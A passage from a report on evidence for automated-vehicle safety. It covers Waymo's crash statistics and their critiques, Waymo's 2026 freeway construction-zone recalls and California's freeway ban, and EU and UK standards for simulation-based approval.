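Learned controllers have also been used in ordinary highway traffic. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of American universities and companies put 100 cars with experimental cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush. The controllers, some of them trained by reinforcement learning, set the cars' speed while people steered. In simulation, a small share of such cars had smoothed stop-and-go waves and saved fuel, and the trial tested whether they would do the same on the road. The trial was too small to measure safety. If each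 car had driven 100 miles a day for five days, together they would have covered 50,000 miles, less than a tenth of the average distance between police-reported crashes.

### Driverless cars on city streets

Waymo has by far the longest published record of driving without a human driver, with 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. That record reflects the performance of complete vehicles, together with their sensors, maps, remote assistance and operating rules. None of the planners in the simulated highway studies drove these miles, and the figures do not show whether search or learning is safer.

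| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. At the average American rate, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance. In 2022, when Waymo had driven 20 million miles, a Bloomberg article quoted by Mcity said the company would need to drive another 500 million miles for even a vague comparison of deaths. It has since driven roughly half of that.

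An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion from older data. The researchers worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Chance could put the Waymo rate anywhere between about 1.0 and 1.6, which is too small a range to explain the gap.

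Driverless companies have to report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, while human drivers often settle small bumps between themselves. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that this makes the two sets of data hard to compare. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22 per cent of the driverless and supervised crashes they read about serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every contact would raise its rate to about 5.8 per million miles, above the human figure. Crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags are a better basis for comparison because people conceal them less often. Waymo still has to raise the human injury count to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that it says are never reported to the police.

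Crash rates also vary by location. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, and Waymo weights it by where its cars drive within each city. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers in three cities but higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In the company's longer record, Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is 84 per cent below the human rate. Both results can be right, because the two studies count different kinds of crash and the earlier one ends in 2024.

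Another objection is that Waymo is compared with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired and often drives an old car. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be useful, but nobody records how many miles they drive. The age of the cars appears to matter little. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than all human-driven cars and 86 per cent fewer than recent models.

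Empty cars could also lower the injury figures, since they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by 82 per cent, the same as crashes with injuries.

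### Why the city record says little about highways

All these human benchmarks from Waymo exclude freeways. The company says its freeway mileage is too small for a separate comparison.

Waymo's advantage could be smaller on highways, judging by the types of crash it reduced most. Its largest reductions were at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and with pedestrians, where it had 7 against 93. A freeway normally has neither. The types most relevant to highways are front-to-rear crashes (88 against 169) and sideways crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction (12 against 68). Together, these were 58 per cent below the expected number, compared with 82 per cent for all injury crashes. They still happened on city streets, so the figure is only weak evidence about highways.

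Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Every rear-end crash between two cars involves one that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers should have about the same rate of each. If so, Waymo's cars are hit from behind nearly seven times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

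IDM traffic produces too few crashes of this kind, and replayed traffic produces far too many. The number on real highways depends on how attentive human drivers are, which no planner study in highway-env measures.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

The most serious freeway problem in 2026, Waymo cars driving into construction zones, did not show up in these crash rates. Waymo had allowed its cars onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In June, it recalled more than 3,800 cars to change their software after cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*). Some had passed signs marking the ramp as closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles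 entered freeway construction zones*).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident had involved police vehicles on Highway 280, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department called the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market. It was the second halt of the year in the state, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

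Later that month, Waymo issued a second recall, covering 4,488 cars, after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. According to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), the company's filing contained no final repair, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

A car may drive at speed into a closed lane, towards people working on the road, without hitting anything. This adds miles to its record but no crash, so a low crash rate can coexist with an imminent hazard. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, presents both. With few freeway miles, even a substantial risk to road workers might not yet have produced a crash.

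The simulated highway tests could not have exposed the fault at any flow or density, because their roads have no closures. The closest test is the blocked corridor of Bulat and colleagues, which checks whether a program recognises that it should not continue. Training or scoring a planner on progress does little to encourage this. A highway simulator could include cones, closed ramps and police cars, but only if the researcher anticipated them.

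### What regulators ask of a simulation

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow manufacturers to submit simulated tests as evidence if they first show that the simulation is credible for that purpose. The table summarises the main conditions and compares them with the published lane-free test, which was not meant as approval evidence but is typical in many respects.

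| Condition | The test by Peridis and colleagues |
|---|---|
| State the purpose and limits of the simulation | Partly met: the road, cars and planners are described, but not the conditions under which the results would hold for real vehicles |
| Document the data behind the models | Not met for real traffic: the researchers chose the vehicle sizes, entry speeds and desired speeds themselves |
| Check the program for coding and numerical errors | Unclear: the delays have the wrong unit, and one repeated collision average has no confirmed explanation |
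| Test how the results depend on the inputs | Met for flow and search budget, but not for sensor errors, delays or other drivers |
| Compare simulated results with physical tests | Not met |
| Estimate the remaining uncertainty | Partly met: five traffic seeds per setting, but only one trained network |

Comparing simulated results with physical tests is the hardest condition for a research group to meet. Nobody has a lane-free motorway on which to check these results, and the highway study by Hoel and colleagues was also done only in simulation. For roads with ordinary lanes, researchers can at least compare simulated speeds, gaps and lane changes with recordings of real traffic. This checks the background drivers, but the tested car's braking and steering still have to be checked on a track.

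Liu and colleagues go further than most, with calibrated traffic, a published crash rate and a real car. Their work would still fall short of linking simulated results to safety on real highways, because the match with Michigan's crash records is not an independent check and the track laps produced no crash rate to compare with the simulated one.

Researchers also have to show that a simulator is credible for a particular use. A simulator that predicts braking distances well may provide good evidence that a car can stop for a queue, but none about how often drivers cut in. A study that reports one collision rate for a whole highway needs a simulator that models both braking and cut-ins accurately.

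Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard for automated vehicles at that of a careful and competent human driver. This is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in the Waymo and IIHS comparisons. It is also harder to measure, because crash records do not show how many miles careful drivers travel. A simulated test of this standard would need an attentive, sober reference driver. The standard IDM simulates driving without distraction or impairment, but it does not account for vehicles in the next lane, so it does not represent competent driving in traffic where others merge.

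Under the EU rules, simulation supplements other evidence. Authorities also examine how the manufacturer manages safety, have the vehicle physically tested and require reports once it is in service. California's order came from in-service evidence. According to Technopolis News, the order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.
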